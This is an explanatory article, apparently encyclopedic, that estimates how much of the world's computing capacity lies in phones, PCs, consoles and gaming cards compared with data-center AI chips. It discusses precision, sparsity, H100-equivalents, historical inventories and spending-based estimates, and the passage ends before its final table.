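# Consumer, gaming and edge hardware as a share of global computing capacity

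## What is counted, and in which units

Consumer and edge hardware is computing equipment used outside data centers: phones, laptops, game consoles, gaming graphics cards, and the processors inside cars, cameras and machines. Each of these billions of devices contains a chip that can multiply and add numbers, which is most of the work in running an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Data centers hold far fewer chips, but much faster ones. The consumer share of the world's computing capacity therefore depends on both the number of devices and their speed. The measured speed of a device can change several-fold depending on the unit used.

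The share matters because it affects who could train a large model on pooled consumer machines, and who could run one on their own machine without anyone noticing. Training produces a model by working through a large body of data and gradually adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, and one machine is enough for a small model. A government that wants to know who is building advanced AI can look for data centers, which use a great deal of electricity and are filled with chips from a handful of suppliers, but it has no comparable view into homes.

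### The device classes

Data-center accelerators are chips for AI work. Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design them, and operators install them by the thousand. Nvidia's H100, on sale since late 2022, is the usual reference chip, although faster ones have followed.

Gaming graphics cards are the consumer hardware most similar to dedicated AI chips. A graphics processor (GPU) draws images by doing the same arithmetic on many points at once, a method that also suits AI models. Nvidia sells its gaming cards as GeForce RTX, and some AI developers use them. A console contains a similar GPU, but the manufacturer decides which software runs on it.

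Phones and most laptops combine a general processor, a small graphics processor and a neural processing unit (NPU) on one chip. The NPU runs AI models at low power, usually with low-precision numbers. Cars, cameras and industrial machines contain embedded processors, which range from very simple controllers to the large chips used for automated driving.

Public counts of AI hardware are mostly limited to data centers. The research organization Epoch AI estimates sales of the flagship AI chips of six companies and deliberately excludes Nvidia's gaming GPUs and its chips for self-driving cars. Estimating a consumer total therefore requires multiplying the number of devices by the computing rate of each. That number should be the installed base, meaning the devices still in use, rather than annual shipments. The installed base depends on how long devices last, which varies by type. Epoch AI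 puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years.

### Operations and precision

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP/s measures how many of these operations a chip performs per second, while FLOP measures a total, such as the number of operations in a training run. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 about 320 years at its full 16-bit rate, or 10,000 H100s about twelve days. For integer operations, manufacturers use OPS instead of FLOP/s, and TOPS for trillions of operations per second.

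The rate on a specification sheet is calculated without running a program. Nvidia's architecture paper for the RTX 5090 generation lists 21,760 arithmetic units and a clock rate of 2.407 billion ticks per second for the RTX 5090, the company's top gaming card. Each unit can multiply two numbers and add a third in one tick, which by convention counts as two operations. Multiplying the number of units by two operations per tick and by the clock rate gives 104.8 trillion operations per second.

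Usable capacity is the part of nominal capacity that remains for a given AI task after limits of memory, communication, availability and software. Utilization is the fraction of the nominal rate that a real workload reaches, and it can be high in a favorable case. In Argmax's *iPhone 17* (2025), a set of tests by a company that sells speech software, an iPhone 16 Pro transcribed ten minutes of audio with a model that relies heavily on arithmetic. The phone's NPU reached more than 15 trillion operations per second out of a theoretical 17.5 trillion. Many workloads have much lower utilization.

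Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number, commonly 32, 16, 8 or 4. Fewer bits mean coarser numbers, but a chip can move and multiply more of them at once. AI models tolerate coarse numbers well, so chip designers have built hardware for them. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying and summing large grids of numbers, and Nvidia builds dedicated units for this, called Tensor Cores. The first generation worked with 16-bit numbers, the H100's generation added an 8-bit format, and the current Blackwell generation added a 4-bit one.

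These dedicated units are why a chip has no single speed. The H100's ordinary arithmetic units perform 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, while its Tensor Cores perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, nearly fifteen times as many. On the RTX 5090, 16-bit matrix arithmetic is only twice as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

A chip's rated speed also depends on how precisely it stores running totals. Multiplying two grids of numbers means adding up long series of products, and the chip can store each total in 16 or 32 bits. Training usually requires 32 bits because small errors would otherwise accumulate. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 16-bit totals and 209.5 trillion with 32-bit totals. For 8-bit floating-point operations, the rates are 838 trillion and 419 trillion. Using the higher figures therefore doubles the estimated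 capacity of these cards.

### Dense and sparse ratings

Many advertised rates assume that half of the numbers in a model are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the hardware skip multiplying by them. Manufacturers call this the sparse rate. The dense rate assumes that the hardware performs every multiplication, and it applies unless a developer has pruned the model to fit the pattern. On the Nvidia chips discussed here, the sparse rate is exactly twice the dense rate.

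Sparse and dense rates are easy to confuse, as the H100 shows. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, both marked with an asterisk. Nvidia explains in a datasheet for the same chip that these figures assume sparsity and fall by half without it. The dense rates are therefore 989.5 trillion and 1,979 trillion, so an unlabelled figure of 1,979 trillion could be either the chip's sparse 16-bit rate or its dense 8-bit rate.

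Figures for gaming cards also need converting to a common precision. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises "3352 AI TOPS", which the architecture paper identifies as a 4-bit, sparse rate. Halving it for sparsity gives 1,676 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, and halving it again for the move to 8 bits gives 838 trillion, a quarter of the advertised figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* also corrects for precision when comparing generations. With both cards measured at 8 bits with sparsity, the RTX 5090 is 27 percent faster than the RTX 4090, whereas the headline figures suggest it is about two and a half times as fast. The same conversion applies to cheaper cards of the same generation, so the 614 AI TOPS in Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5060 Family* comes to roughly 154 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second.

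Some ratings cannot be converted because they omit the precision. Beebom, a technology site, lists the NPU in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, a chip for expensive Android phones, at "Up to 100 TOPS". Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief* lists support for formats from 2-bit integers to 16-bit floating-point numbers. If the rating is for 8-bit operations, the phone has about 5 percent of the computing capacity of an H100. If it is for 4-bit operations, the share is probably closer to half that. All About Circuits reports 80 TOPS for the NPU in Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme, a laptop chip, a figure that is also hard to convert without knowing the precision.

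### The H100-equivalent

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines a chip's H100e as its theoretical number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 chip has a dense 8-bit rate of 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100e. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

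The unit is defined at 8-bit precision, although much training uses 16-bit. Because 16-bit numbers take up twice the space, the H100 processes half as many at a time and delivers 989.5 trillion operations per second. Either precision works if both sides of a comparison use it. Dividing an 8-bit consumer total by the H100's 16-bit rate doubles the result, and if the consumer figures also assume sparsity, the result is four times too high.

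The H100e also does not account for memory or the links between chips, so a thousand phones that add up to some number of H100e cannot necessarily do what that many H100s can.

### Five chips compared

The table gives dense rates in trillions of operations per second. The last column lists the largest sparse figure Nvidia publishes for each of its chips, only to help readers recognize the chip's advertised number.

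| Chip | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Sparse figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (data center) | 67 | 989.5 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 3,958 (8-bit) |
| GeForce RTX 5090 (top gaming card) | 104.8 | 209.5 | 838 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 3,352 (4-bit) |
| GeForce RTX 5070 (mid-range gaming card) | 30.9 | 61.7 | 246.9 | 12 GB | 672 GB/s | 988 (4-bit) |
| Xbox Series X (console) | 12 | 24 | 49 | 16 GB | 560 GB/s for 10 of the 16 GB | none |
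| iPhone 17 Pro (phone) | 2.5 | 17.5 | 35 | 12 GB | 77 GB/s | none |

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from its own memory. The 32-bit column covers ordinary arithmetic units. For the two gaming cards, the 16-bit column gives the rate with 32-bit running totals, as in training. Their 8-bit column gives the integer rate, which equals the faster of the two 8-bit floating-point rates. The console row uses rounded figures that Microsoft gave around the console's 2020 launch.

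The phone row has the weakest sources. Apple does not publish operations per second on its specification sheets, and its *iPhone 18 Pro Technical Specifications* lists the number of processor cores and little else about speed. The row therefore describes the previous model and relies on outside sources. The 32-bit rate and the bandwidth come from a third-party database entry, HMC Tech's *Apple 6-Core A19 Pro Full Specs*, and the memory size comes from a benchmark listing, Basemark's *iPhone 17 Pro*. The 8-bit rate comes from MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026), which puts the iPhone's NPU at about 35 trillion operations per second for three chip generations in a row. MacRumors does not state the precision, but an 8-bit rate is consistent with Argmax's figure for 16-bit work on the iPhone 16 Pro, 17.5 trillion, which is exactly half as large.

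Apple (2026) claims that the chip in the iPhone 18 Pro has twice the AI processing power of its predecessor and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. If the doubling applies to the 8-bit rate, the new phone would reach about 70 trillion operations per second.

The number of these phones needed to equal one H100 depends on the precision of the arithmetic. It is 27 at 32 bits and 57 at both 16 and 8 bits, so the phone's performance relative to the H100 falls by about half at the precisions AI models use. The phone's 32-bit figure comes from its graphics processor and the other two from its NPU, but this does not explain the drop, which also appears in measurements of a single processor. *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* (Zakharko, 2025) reports that the graphics processor of an ordinary iPhone 17 reached 1.88, 7.5 and 13.5 trillion operations per second at 32, 16 and 8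 bits. Based on the H100's nominal rates, it would take 36, 132 and 147 of those phones to equal one H100. These measurements are close to best-case, because Zakharko kept the data in the chip's fastest memory, took the highest of repeated runs, and tested outdoors on a cold evening to keep the phone cool.

The gaming card's relative performance changes even more with precision. At 32 bits, one RTX 5090 outperforms an H100 by more than half. At 16 bits it runs at about a fifth of the H100's rate, and at 8 bits about two fifths, or one fifth if the running totals must be kept at 32 bits. The ratios between consumer devices also change. The console equals almost five phones at 32 bits but fewer than one and a half at 16, because Apple's phone has a dedicated AI block and Microsoft's console relies on its graphics processor.

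Even comparing figures labelled "32-bit" can produce a large error. The H100's Tensor Cores also accept 32-bit numbers, but round them to a shorter format called TF32 before multiplying. Nvidia's sparse figure for this is 989 trillion operations per second, so the dense rate is about 495 trillion. The iPhone 17 Pro's 2.5 trillion is about 1/200 of that dense rate, but 1/27 of the H100's rate in the plain 32-bit column.

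The numerical precision used for counting changes the totals. A hundred million iPhone 17 Pros would have the nominal 8-bit capacity of about 1.8 million H100s, close to Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Counted at 32 bits, on ordinary arithmetic units, the same phones would match 3.7 million H100s.

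## Inventories and spending-based estimates, 1986 to 2023

Researchers estimate the world's total computing capacity either by counting devices and multiplying by the speed of each, or by dividing the money spent on hardware by the price of a unit of computing. The most detailed count covers 1986 to 2007, before AI data centers existed on today's scale. The main spending estimates are for 2015 and 2023.

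### Counting devices

Martin Hilbert of the University of Southern California and Priscila López of the Open University of Catalonia made the count. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), published in *Science*, covered 60 technologies, including every common kind of computer. They described their choices a year later in a two-part article, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012).

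For each class of device, they multiplied the number of units installed by the performance of one unit, then added up the classes. They gave each year's purchases a separate speed because the machines in use in any year include older, slower ones. They took the figures for computing from about 300 sources, including lists of supercomputers, collections of speed tests, sales figures and product specifications. They filled in missing years by interpolating between the years around them, and looked for a reasonable middle value when sources contradicted each other. For countries without data, they used an average profile of either developed countries or the rest of the world.

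Hilbert and López measured performance in instructions per second (IPS). An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. They took their ratings from Dhrystone 1.1, a small test program that manufacturers and hobbyists ran on many machines in the 1980s and 1990s. In the second part of their article, they concede that such ratings favor some processor designs over others. They chose Dhrystone because ratings for old machines were easy to find, and because the publishers of SPEC, a rival set of tests, had revised it too often for comparisons across two decades.

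They sorted the hardware into two groups. General-purpose computers run whatever the user chooses: PCs, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, game consoles, phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers do a fixed job inside another machine. They sampled three kinds of these: signal processors, which convert between analog and digital signals in modems, cameras and phones; microcontrollers, which run appliances and car parts; and graphics chips. A single device often contains hardware from both groups, such as a PC with a general-purpose main processor and an application-specific graphics chip.

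Hilbert and López estimate that general-purpose and application-specific hardware together performed at most 730 trillion instructions per second (730 tera-IPS) in 1986. Their figure rises to 22.5 peta-IPS in 1993, 1.8 exa-IPS in 2000 and 196 exa-IPS in 2007, where each prefix is a thousand times the one before. Total capacity therefore grew about 270,000-fold in 21 years. General-purpose capacity grew by 61 percent a year and application-specific capacity by 86 percent, so the general-purpose share fell from 41 percent in 1986 to 3 percent in 2007.

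Microcontrollers provided most of the world's capacity until the mid-1990s, when graphics chips overtook them. By 2007 graphics chips made up 97 percent of the application-specific sample, or about 94 percent of everything in the inventory.

### The split among general-purpose computers

Two figures of 41 percent for 1986 are easy to confuse. Pocket calculators made up 41 percent of general-purpose computing capacity that year, according to the *Science* paper, and general-purpose computers made up 41 percent of total capacity. Calculators therefore held about 17 percent of the world total.

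The table gives the split within the general-purpose group. The smaller entries for 1986 and the phone share for 2000 are less certain than the rest because they come from *No kidding* (2011), a blog post quoting a press report on the study. The last column weights each class by the hours people spent using it.

| Class | 1986 | 2000 | 2007 | 2007, weighted by hours of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
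| Pocket calculators | 41% | close to 0 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Personal computers | 33% | 86% | 66% | 52% |
| Servers and mainframes | 17% | about 11% together with consoles | 3% | 11% |
| Game consoles | 9% | see servers | 25% | 20% |
| Mobile phones and handhelds | none listed | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Supercomputers | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Group total | 300 tera-IPS | 290 peta-IPS | 6.4 exa-IPS | |

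In research notes discussed below, Vipul Naik swaps the two smallest figures for 2007, giving supercomputers 0.03 percent of capacity and calculators 0.3 percent. His version must be wrong, because people used only 6 to 9 percent of total capacity, even on a generous definition of use. Supercomputers could not have supplied 4 percent of that use with 0.03 percent of the capacity.

Popular Science's *All the Digital Data In the World* reported that consoles had about 80 times the installed computing capacity of the world's supercomputers. Weighted by hours of use, the ratio was 5 to 1, because supercomputers run around the clock and consoles sit idle most of the day.

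### Installed capacity and use

The inventory measures what machines could do if they all ran at full speed all the time. López and Hilbert (2012), in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity*, call this the maximum installed capacity. It corresponds to nominal capacity and doesn't measure how much of a home computer's capacity someone else could use.

For general-purpose computers, they also roughly corrected for use by multiplying each class's capacity by the share of the day in which people reported using it. This left between 5.8 and 9.1 percent of the installed total. The correction changes the ranking of the classes considerably in the early years. Servers and mainframes had 17 percent of general-purpose capacity in 1986 but 89 percent of the capacity in use, because few people used a pocket calculator for hours a day.

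Even the corrected figure is too high, because a computer uses almost none of its capacity while its owner types a letter. Hilbert and López had no statistics on how heavily processors were used while switched on. They note that this omission overstates the contribution of devices such as phones, which people use for long periods at low load, and understates that of supercomputers, which run near their limits.

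### What the inventory can establish about consumer hardware

Counting capacity by type of device makes it possible to separate consumer hardware from the rest. Servers, mainframes and supercomputers held 3.3 percent of general-purpose capacity in 2007. The rest was in PCs, consoles and phones, though many of the PCs were in offices. Servers and supercomputers held about 0.1 percent of the full 196 exa-IPS.

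The second percentage depends on how one compares a graphics chip with an ordinary processor. Manufacturers rate graphics chips in floating-point operations per second, and Hilbert and López converted those ratings into instructions per second. No exact conversion exists, because Dhrystone tests ordinary program code, which branches and jumps in ways that graphics chips handle poorly. About 94 percent of the 2007 total relies on this conversion. If it overstated the capacity of graphics chips tenfold, the world total would drop to about 31 exa-IPS, and servers and supercomputers would hold 0.7 percent of it. Their share stays tiny under any reasonable conversion, but the total could be several times too large.

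The sample of embedded chips is also incomplete. Hilbert and López included only three kinds because those were enough to show that application-specific chips had more capacity than general-purpose computers. Any chips they missed would mostly be in appliances, vehicles and machines, so adding them would further raise the share of capacity outside data centers. However, the inventory does not separate out the graphics chips and controllers inside servers, which inflates that share slightly.

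The evidence is strong that nearly all nominal computing capacity was outside data centers in 2007. That evidence does not apply to the present, because the inventory predates the mass purchase of graphics processors for AI and the later updates on Hilbert's page cover only storage and telecommunications. Anyone who wanted a later total for computing had to extrapolate or find another method.

### Extrapolation and the cost check

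In February 2014, Naik compiled notes on the world's computing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He guessed that all computers running at full capacity could perform 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOPS (10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s), and that they were actually performing 0.1 to 10 zettaFLOPS. Naik called the figures a "guesstimate", and the notes carry a warning that nobody had independently checked them. He added that running everything at full capacity would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

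The low end of his range roughly matches the old trend. At 86 percent growth a year, 196 exa-IPS would become 8 to 15 zetta-IPS after six or seven years. The inventory does not support the upper end, which is a hundred times higher.

AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, objected that the world could not have paid for so much hardware. The cheapest computing it knew of came from graphics cards, at about $3 per billion FLOP/s, or $1 a year if the hardware lasts three years. Maintaining 10^22 FLOP/s would therefore cost at least $10 trillion a year, which AI Impacts put at more than 13 percent of world product (then around $80 trillion). The upper end of Naik's range would cost 13 times world product.

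Katja Grace made the same comparison with wealth in a post on the AI Impacts blog (Grace 2016). She assumed that capacity had tripled since Naik wrote, and priced the resulting stock at between $100 trillion and $10,000 trillion, when total global wealth was about $250 trillion. She thought unusually cheap large projects were unlikely to explain the gap, since her prices already included supercomputers. Titan, an American supercomputer built from graphics and ordinary processors, did not seem to be any cheaper per operation than its parts.

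AI Impacts then estimated the total from spending. Market reports suggested that the world spent between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, that buys 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Three years of such purchases total 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

That sum is probably too high, since spending was lower in earlier years and much hardware costs more than the cheapest cards, although longer lifetimes and falling prices are reasons it could be too low. After weighing these factors, AI Impacts lowered the bottom of the range by a factor of four, to 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This was less than the inventory's total for 2007, and the world's stock seemed unlikely to have shrunk, so AI Impacts raised the bottom to 2 × 10^20, which is the 2007 total with one instruction treated as one floating-point operation. The published range for the end of 2015 is therefore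 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and only the upper limit comes from spending.

### The growth puzzle and the price behind it

If the 2015 range is right, the world's capacity grew by a factor of 1 to 7.5 after 2007, or 0 to 25 percent a year. Before 2007 it had grown by more than 60 percent a year in one group and more than 80 percent in the other. AI Impacts found the slowdown surprising and could not explain it, but suggested that prices had fallen more slowly or that people had cut back on hardware.

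Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, noted that the official US price index for semiconductors had barely fallen in recent years, after falling steeply from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s. They found the slowdown puzzling because processors had kept improving rapidly. The index is therefore weak evidence that computing had stopped getting cheaper.

A check that Grace added to her post suggests a simpler explanation. She priced the 2007 inventory at $5 per billion instructions per second and got a total value of $1 trillion, or 1.5 percent of that year's world product. The inventory therefore passes the test that Naik's extrapolation failed. But AI Impacts used a price of $3 for 2015, which implies that computing became only 40 percent cheaper in eight years. If prices fell that slowly, the stock could have kept its old growth rate only with an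 enormous rise in spending. Much of the puzzle results from these two prices, which came from different sources and refer to different units.

The cost objection depends on the same $3 price. If the cheapest graphics cards actually cost a tenth as much per operation, the bottom of Naik's range would take a little over 1 percent of world product a year. The spending method's upper limit would rise to 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which is inside Naik's range and in line with the old trend. AI Impacts has since marked the page as out of date and possibly inaccurate even for 2015. The check against world product still rules out the upper part of Naik's range, which would have been unaffordable even at a tenth of the price, but whether it rules out the lower part depends on the $3 price.

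### The 2023 estimate

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) replaced the single price and the three-year lifetime with yearly figures. It covers only graphics processors and TPUs, the accelerators Google designs for its own data centers. Its central estimate is 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts started with annual spending on GPUs, using totals published by consulting firms for 2017 to 2022 and a fitted curve for the other years. It multiplied each year's spending by the number of FLOP/s a dollar bought that year, using a trend that Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu had fitted to a dataset of GPUs. It then subtracted the capacity of chips that had since failed and added up what was left from every year to get the stock.

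| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on GPUs | exponential trend before 2017; no growth from 2022 to 2023 | slow linear growth before 2017, fast growth after | no change from 2010 to 2017; exponential growth into 2023 |
| FLOP/s per dollar | trend for machine-learning GPUs | trend for all GPUs | trend for the GPUs with the best value |
| Lifetime | 3 years on average | 6 years on average | every GPU since 2010 still exists |
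| All GPUs (FLOP/s) | 1.40 × 10^21 | 3.95 × 10^21 | 7.71 × 10^21 |
| All TPUs (FLOP/s) | 9 × 10^18 | 2.93 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^19 |
| Sum (FLOP/s) | 1.41 × 10^21 | 3.98 × 10^21 | 7.77 × 10^21 |

AI Impacts calls the lifetimes highly speculative. The six-year average comes from anecdotal claims that a GPU lasts five years under heavy use and seven or more under moderate use. The three-year average comes from a study of Titan's GPUs. In both versions, individual chips' lifetimes vary around the average with a standard deviation of a year and a half.

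Google does not disclose how many TPUs it owns. It had announced that its Oklahoma data center had a capacity of 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and TPUs appeared to be in seven of its data centers. AI Impacts' low estimate counts Oklahoma alone, and its high estimate assumes seven sites of the same capacity. Its central estimate assumes that each site had the same number of chips, of whichever generations Google offered there.

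AI Impacts added GPU figures for 32-bit operations to TPU figures for a 16-bit format, reasoning that the two formats cover the same range of numbers. This was a mistake, because a format's range has no bearing on how fast a chip processes numbers in that format. The effect on the total is small, since TPUs contribute less than 1 percent.

AI Impacts tested the plausibility of the total by comparing it with the training of PaLM, a large language model that Google trained over 64 days. The run used about 0.01 percent of the estimated world capacity, which seemed reasonable, but so would a total several times larger or smaller. In December 2024 AI Impacts added a note that the figures probably describe maximum performance, which would make them nominal, like those in the inventory.

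The 2023 figure does not continue the older series. The inventory implies that graphics chips could perform about 1.8 × 10^20 instructions per second in 2007. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, capacity grew about 21 percent a year from 2007 to 2023 under the central estimate and about 27 percent under the high estimate. Growth may have slowed that much, but the conversion that Hilbert and López applied to graphics chips may also have inflated the 2007 figure, or the market reports may have missed some of the hardware.

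### Why spending does not give the consumer share

The 2023 total cannot be divided between homes and data centers because the totals AI Impacts used do not separate types of GPU, which include gaming cards, the graphics blocks in laptop chips and server accelerators. AI Impacts could not see the full reports, which are behind a paywall. A sample of one report suggested that it counted revenue from integrated graphics, including Apple's. If the reports covered only separate graphics cards, AI Impacts warns, the true total could be much higher, and most of the missing capacity would be in consumer devices.

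The calculation also applies one trend in FLOP/s per dollar to all spending in each year. Its low and high versions use different trends for machine-learning GPUs and for the best-value GPUs, so what a dollar buys depends on the type of chip. A correct split would need separate prices, sales figures and lifetimes for each type. If data-center accelerators wear out after three years and home cards last seven, consumer hardware makes up a larger share of the surviving stock than of sales.

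Measuring capacity at 32-bit precision also favors gaming cards over data-center chips, as with the RTX 5090 and the H100. Even a perfect split of the 2023 total would therefore overstate how much AI work consumer hardware could do. A better split needs unit counts of accelerators, which analysts have published for the years since 2022.

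## Estimates from shipments, surveys and specifications since 2022

At the end of 2025, consumer devices probably held about 64 percent of the combined nominal capacity of consumer hardware and data-center AI chips, counted in 8-bit operations. Their share was about 60 percent at 16 bits and 85 percent at 32 bits. Data centers have since added capacity so quickly that they probably matched consumer devices at 8 bits around the third quarter of 2026.

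These figures have wide margins, mostly because the consumer total is the product of assumed device numbers and assumed average speeds. The author made these assumptions and did the arithmetic that combines them with published figures. The consumer share at 8 bits is 40 percent under less generous assumptions and 79 percent under more generous ones.

### AI chips in data centers

Epoch AI infers most chip sales from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes quarterly revenue from AI computing products, splits it among chip generations using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. For Google, it starts from what Google pays Broadcom, which handles the TPU's physical design and orders its manufacture. The Amazon figures rely mainly on a volume Amazon disclosed, and the Huawei figures on outside analysts.

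Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. These figures provide a partial check on Epoch AI's model, which gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's figures instead would add about 0.9 million H100e, or roughly 5 percent of the world total at the time. Other parts of the series are less certain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two, and the Amazon estimates are the weakest.

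Estimates of the cumulative stock of AI chips vary. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e); The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the data to January 8. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports 17.1 million from Stanford University's AI Index 2026. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

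These totals differ mostly because they cover different periods. The quarterly rows that Epoch AI published in January add up to 16.5 million H100e through September 2025, or 18.1 million with the incomplete fourth-quarter entries. Complete data for that quarter would bring the total close to 20 million.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. This count, which isn't adjusted for speed, happens to match the total of 20 million H100e because slow chips offset fast ones. Google's TPU v5e counts as 0.2 H100e and Nvidia's B300 as 2.5.

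Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 had not yet been installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. It does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired, but this matters little because the stock is young, with chips sold from 2022 through March 2023 making up only 2 percent of the 20 million.

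The growth figures are more recent than the totals. In an update of October 29, 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. It also found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, in the fiscal quarter that ended in July.

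A later update to Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports in its headline that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, this compares all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to the same quarter of 2025. The January rows give 12.6 million H100e for the earlier date, so the estimated total for mid-2026 is about 33 million.

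That calculation combines two editions of the data, and Epoch AI may have revised its figures between them. A second method gives nearly the same answer. Companies added 5.8 million H100e in the first half of 2025. If additions grew 2.5-fold, companies added about 14 million in the first half of 2026, which implies a total of 34 million at the end of 2025.

A third calculation starts from Epoch AI's *Data centers*, which covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The five largest by power together have 4.4 gigawatts and 4.85 million H100e. At the same ratio, all 99 would hold about 17 million H100e, or somewhat fewer if the smaller sites have older chips. Epoch AI estimates that its site database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Dividing 17 million by 46 percent gives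 about 37 million H100e in operation, and the interval gives 22 to 57 million. This result is not independent evidence for the sales series, because Epoch AI calculates the coverage from its own sales data, but it does suggest that the current series contains close to 33 million H100e sold by mid-2026.

Nominal operations also understate how much newer chips have improved at some tasks. The stock's capacity grew 4.6-fold over the same year on Epoch AI's index of how many requests from AI agents a chip could serve at once.

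### Consumer devices

Counting consumer devices requires several kinds of data. Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm, tracks shipments of graphics cards, but shipments do not show how many older cards are still in use. Valve surveys the computers of people who use Steam, its online game store, but the survey shows the mix of cards only as percentages of a sample of players. Cumulative console sales and cumulative phone and PC shipments include devices that their owners no longer use.

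The estimate below uses round assumptions for the end of 2025 instead of numbers from these sources, so that a reader with better data can replace any assumption. Each cell gives the low, middle and high values, or one value where all three are the same. The rates are averages per device, in trillions of dense operations per second.

| Class | Devices in use (millions) | 32-bit rate | 16-bit rate | 8-bit rate |
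|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming graphics cards | 150 / 250 / 350 | 6 / 10 / 14 | 12 / 20 / 28 | 48 / 80 / 112 |
| Current consoles | 100 / 130 / 160 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| PCs without a gaming card | 1,000 / 1,200 / 1,500 | 0.5 / 1 / 1.5 | 1 / 2 / 7 | 2 / 4 / 14 |
| Phones and tablets | 4,000 / 5,000 / 6,000 | 0.25 / 0.6 / 1 | 1.75 / 4 / 7 | 3.5 / 8 / 14 |

The first row includes the separate graphics chips in gaming laptops. If people bought 40 million cards a year and kept each for six years, 240 million would be in use, close to the middle value. The middle 8-bit rate is about half that of an RTX 5060, one of the cheaper current cards.

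The average speed of these cards is uncertain because the fastest ones are much faster than the rest. Ten million RTX 5090s would make up 4 percent of the assumed cards but supply about 40 percent of the class's 8-bit capacity. The table's 8-bit figures are somewhat too high because they are based on an 8-bit integer rate of eight times the 32-bit rate for every card. Current Nvidia cards reach that ratio, but older cards without Tensor Cores do not.

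The console row assumes that the average current machine is three quarters as fast as an Xbox Series X, and it omits older consoles. The count varies less than in the other rows because console makers have published sales figures for most of their machines and each model has a fixed speed.

Most PCs have no gaming card and use a small graphics processor on the same chip as the main processor. The newest of these graphics processors can be fast. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* (DeLong, 2026), the economist Brad DeLong rates his Mac Studio, an expensive Apple desktop, at about 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An average of 4 trillion assumes such machines are still rare among the PCs in use. The high value also counts, in one PC in ten, an NPU that performs 80 trillion operations per second, the figure reported for Qualcomm's fastest laptop chip.

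For phones and tablets, the low rates are a tenth of the iPhone 17 Pro's, the middle rates are slightly under a quarter, and the high rates are 40 percent. The middle 8-bit rate, 8 trillion operations per second, would be the average if a fifth of all phones matched that iPhone and the rest performed about 1 trillion each. The 32-bit rate is for the phone's graphics processor, and the other two are for its NPU.

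Other edge hardware is harder to count but probably adds little. Twenty million cars that each performed 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second would add 1 million H100e. A billion cameras that each performed 1 trillion operations per second would add another 500,000. Together they would raise the share of capacity outside data centers by about one percentage point. The estimate also leaves out CPUs, which are slow at matrix arithmetic, in consumer devices and servers.

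### The consumer share at three precisions

The next table converts the middle values into millions of H100s by dividing each column by the H100's rate at the same precision. Each range runs from the result with all four low values to the result with all four high values.

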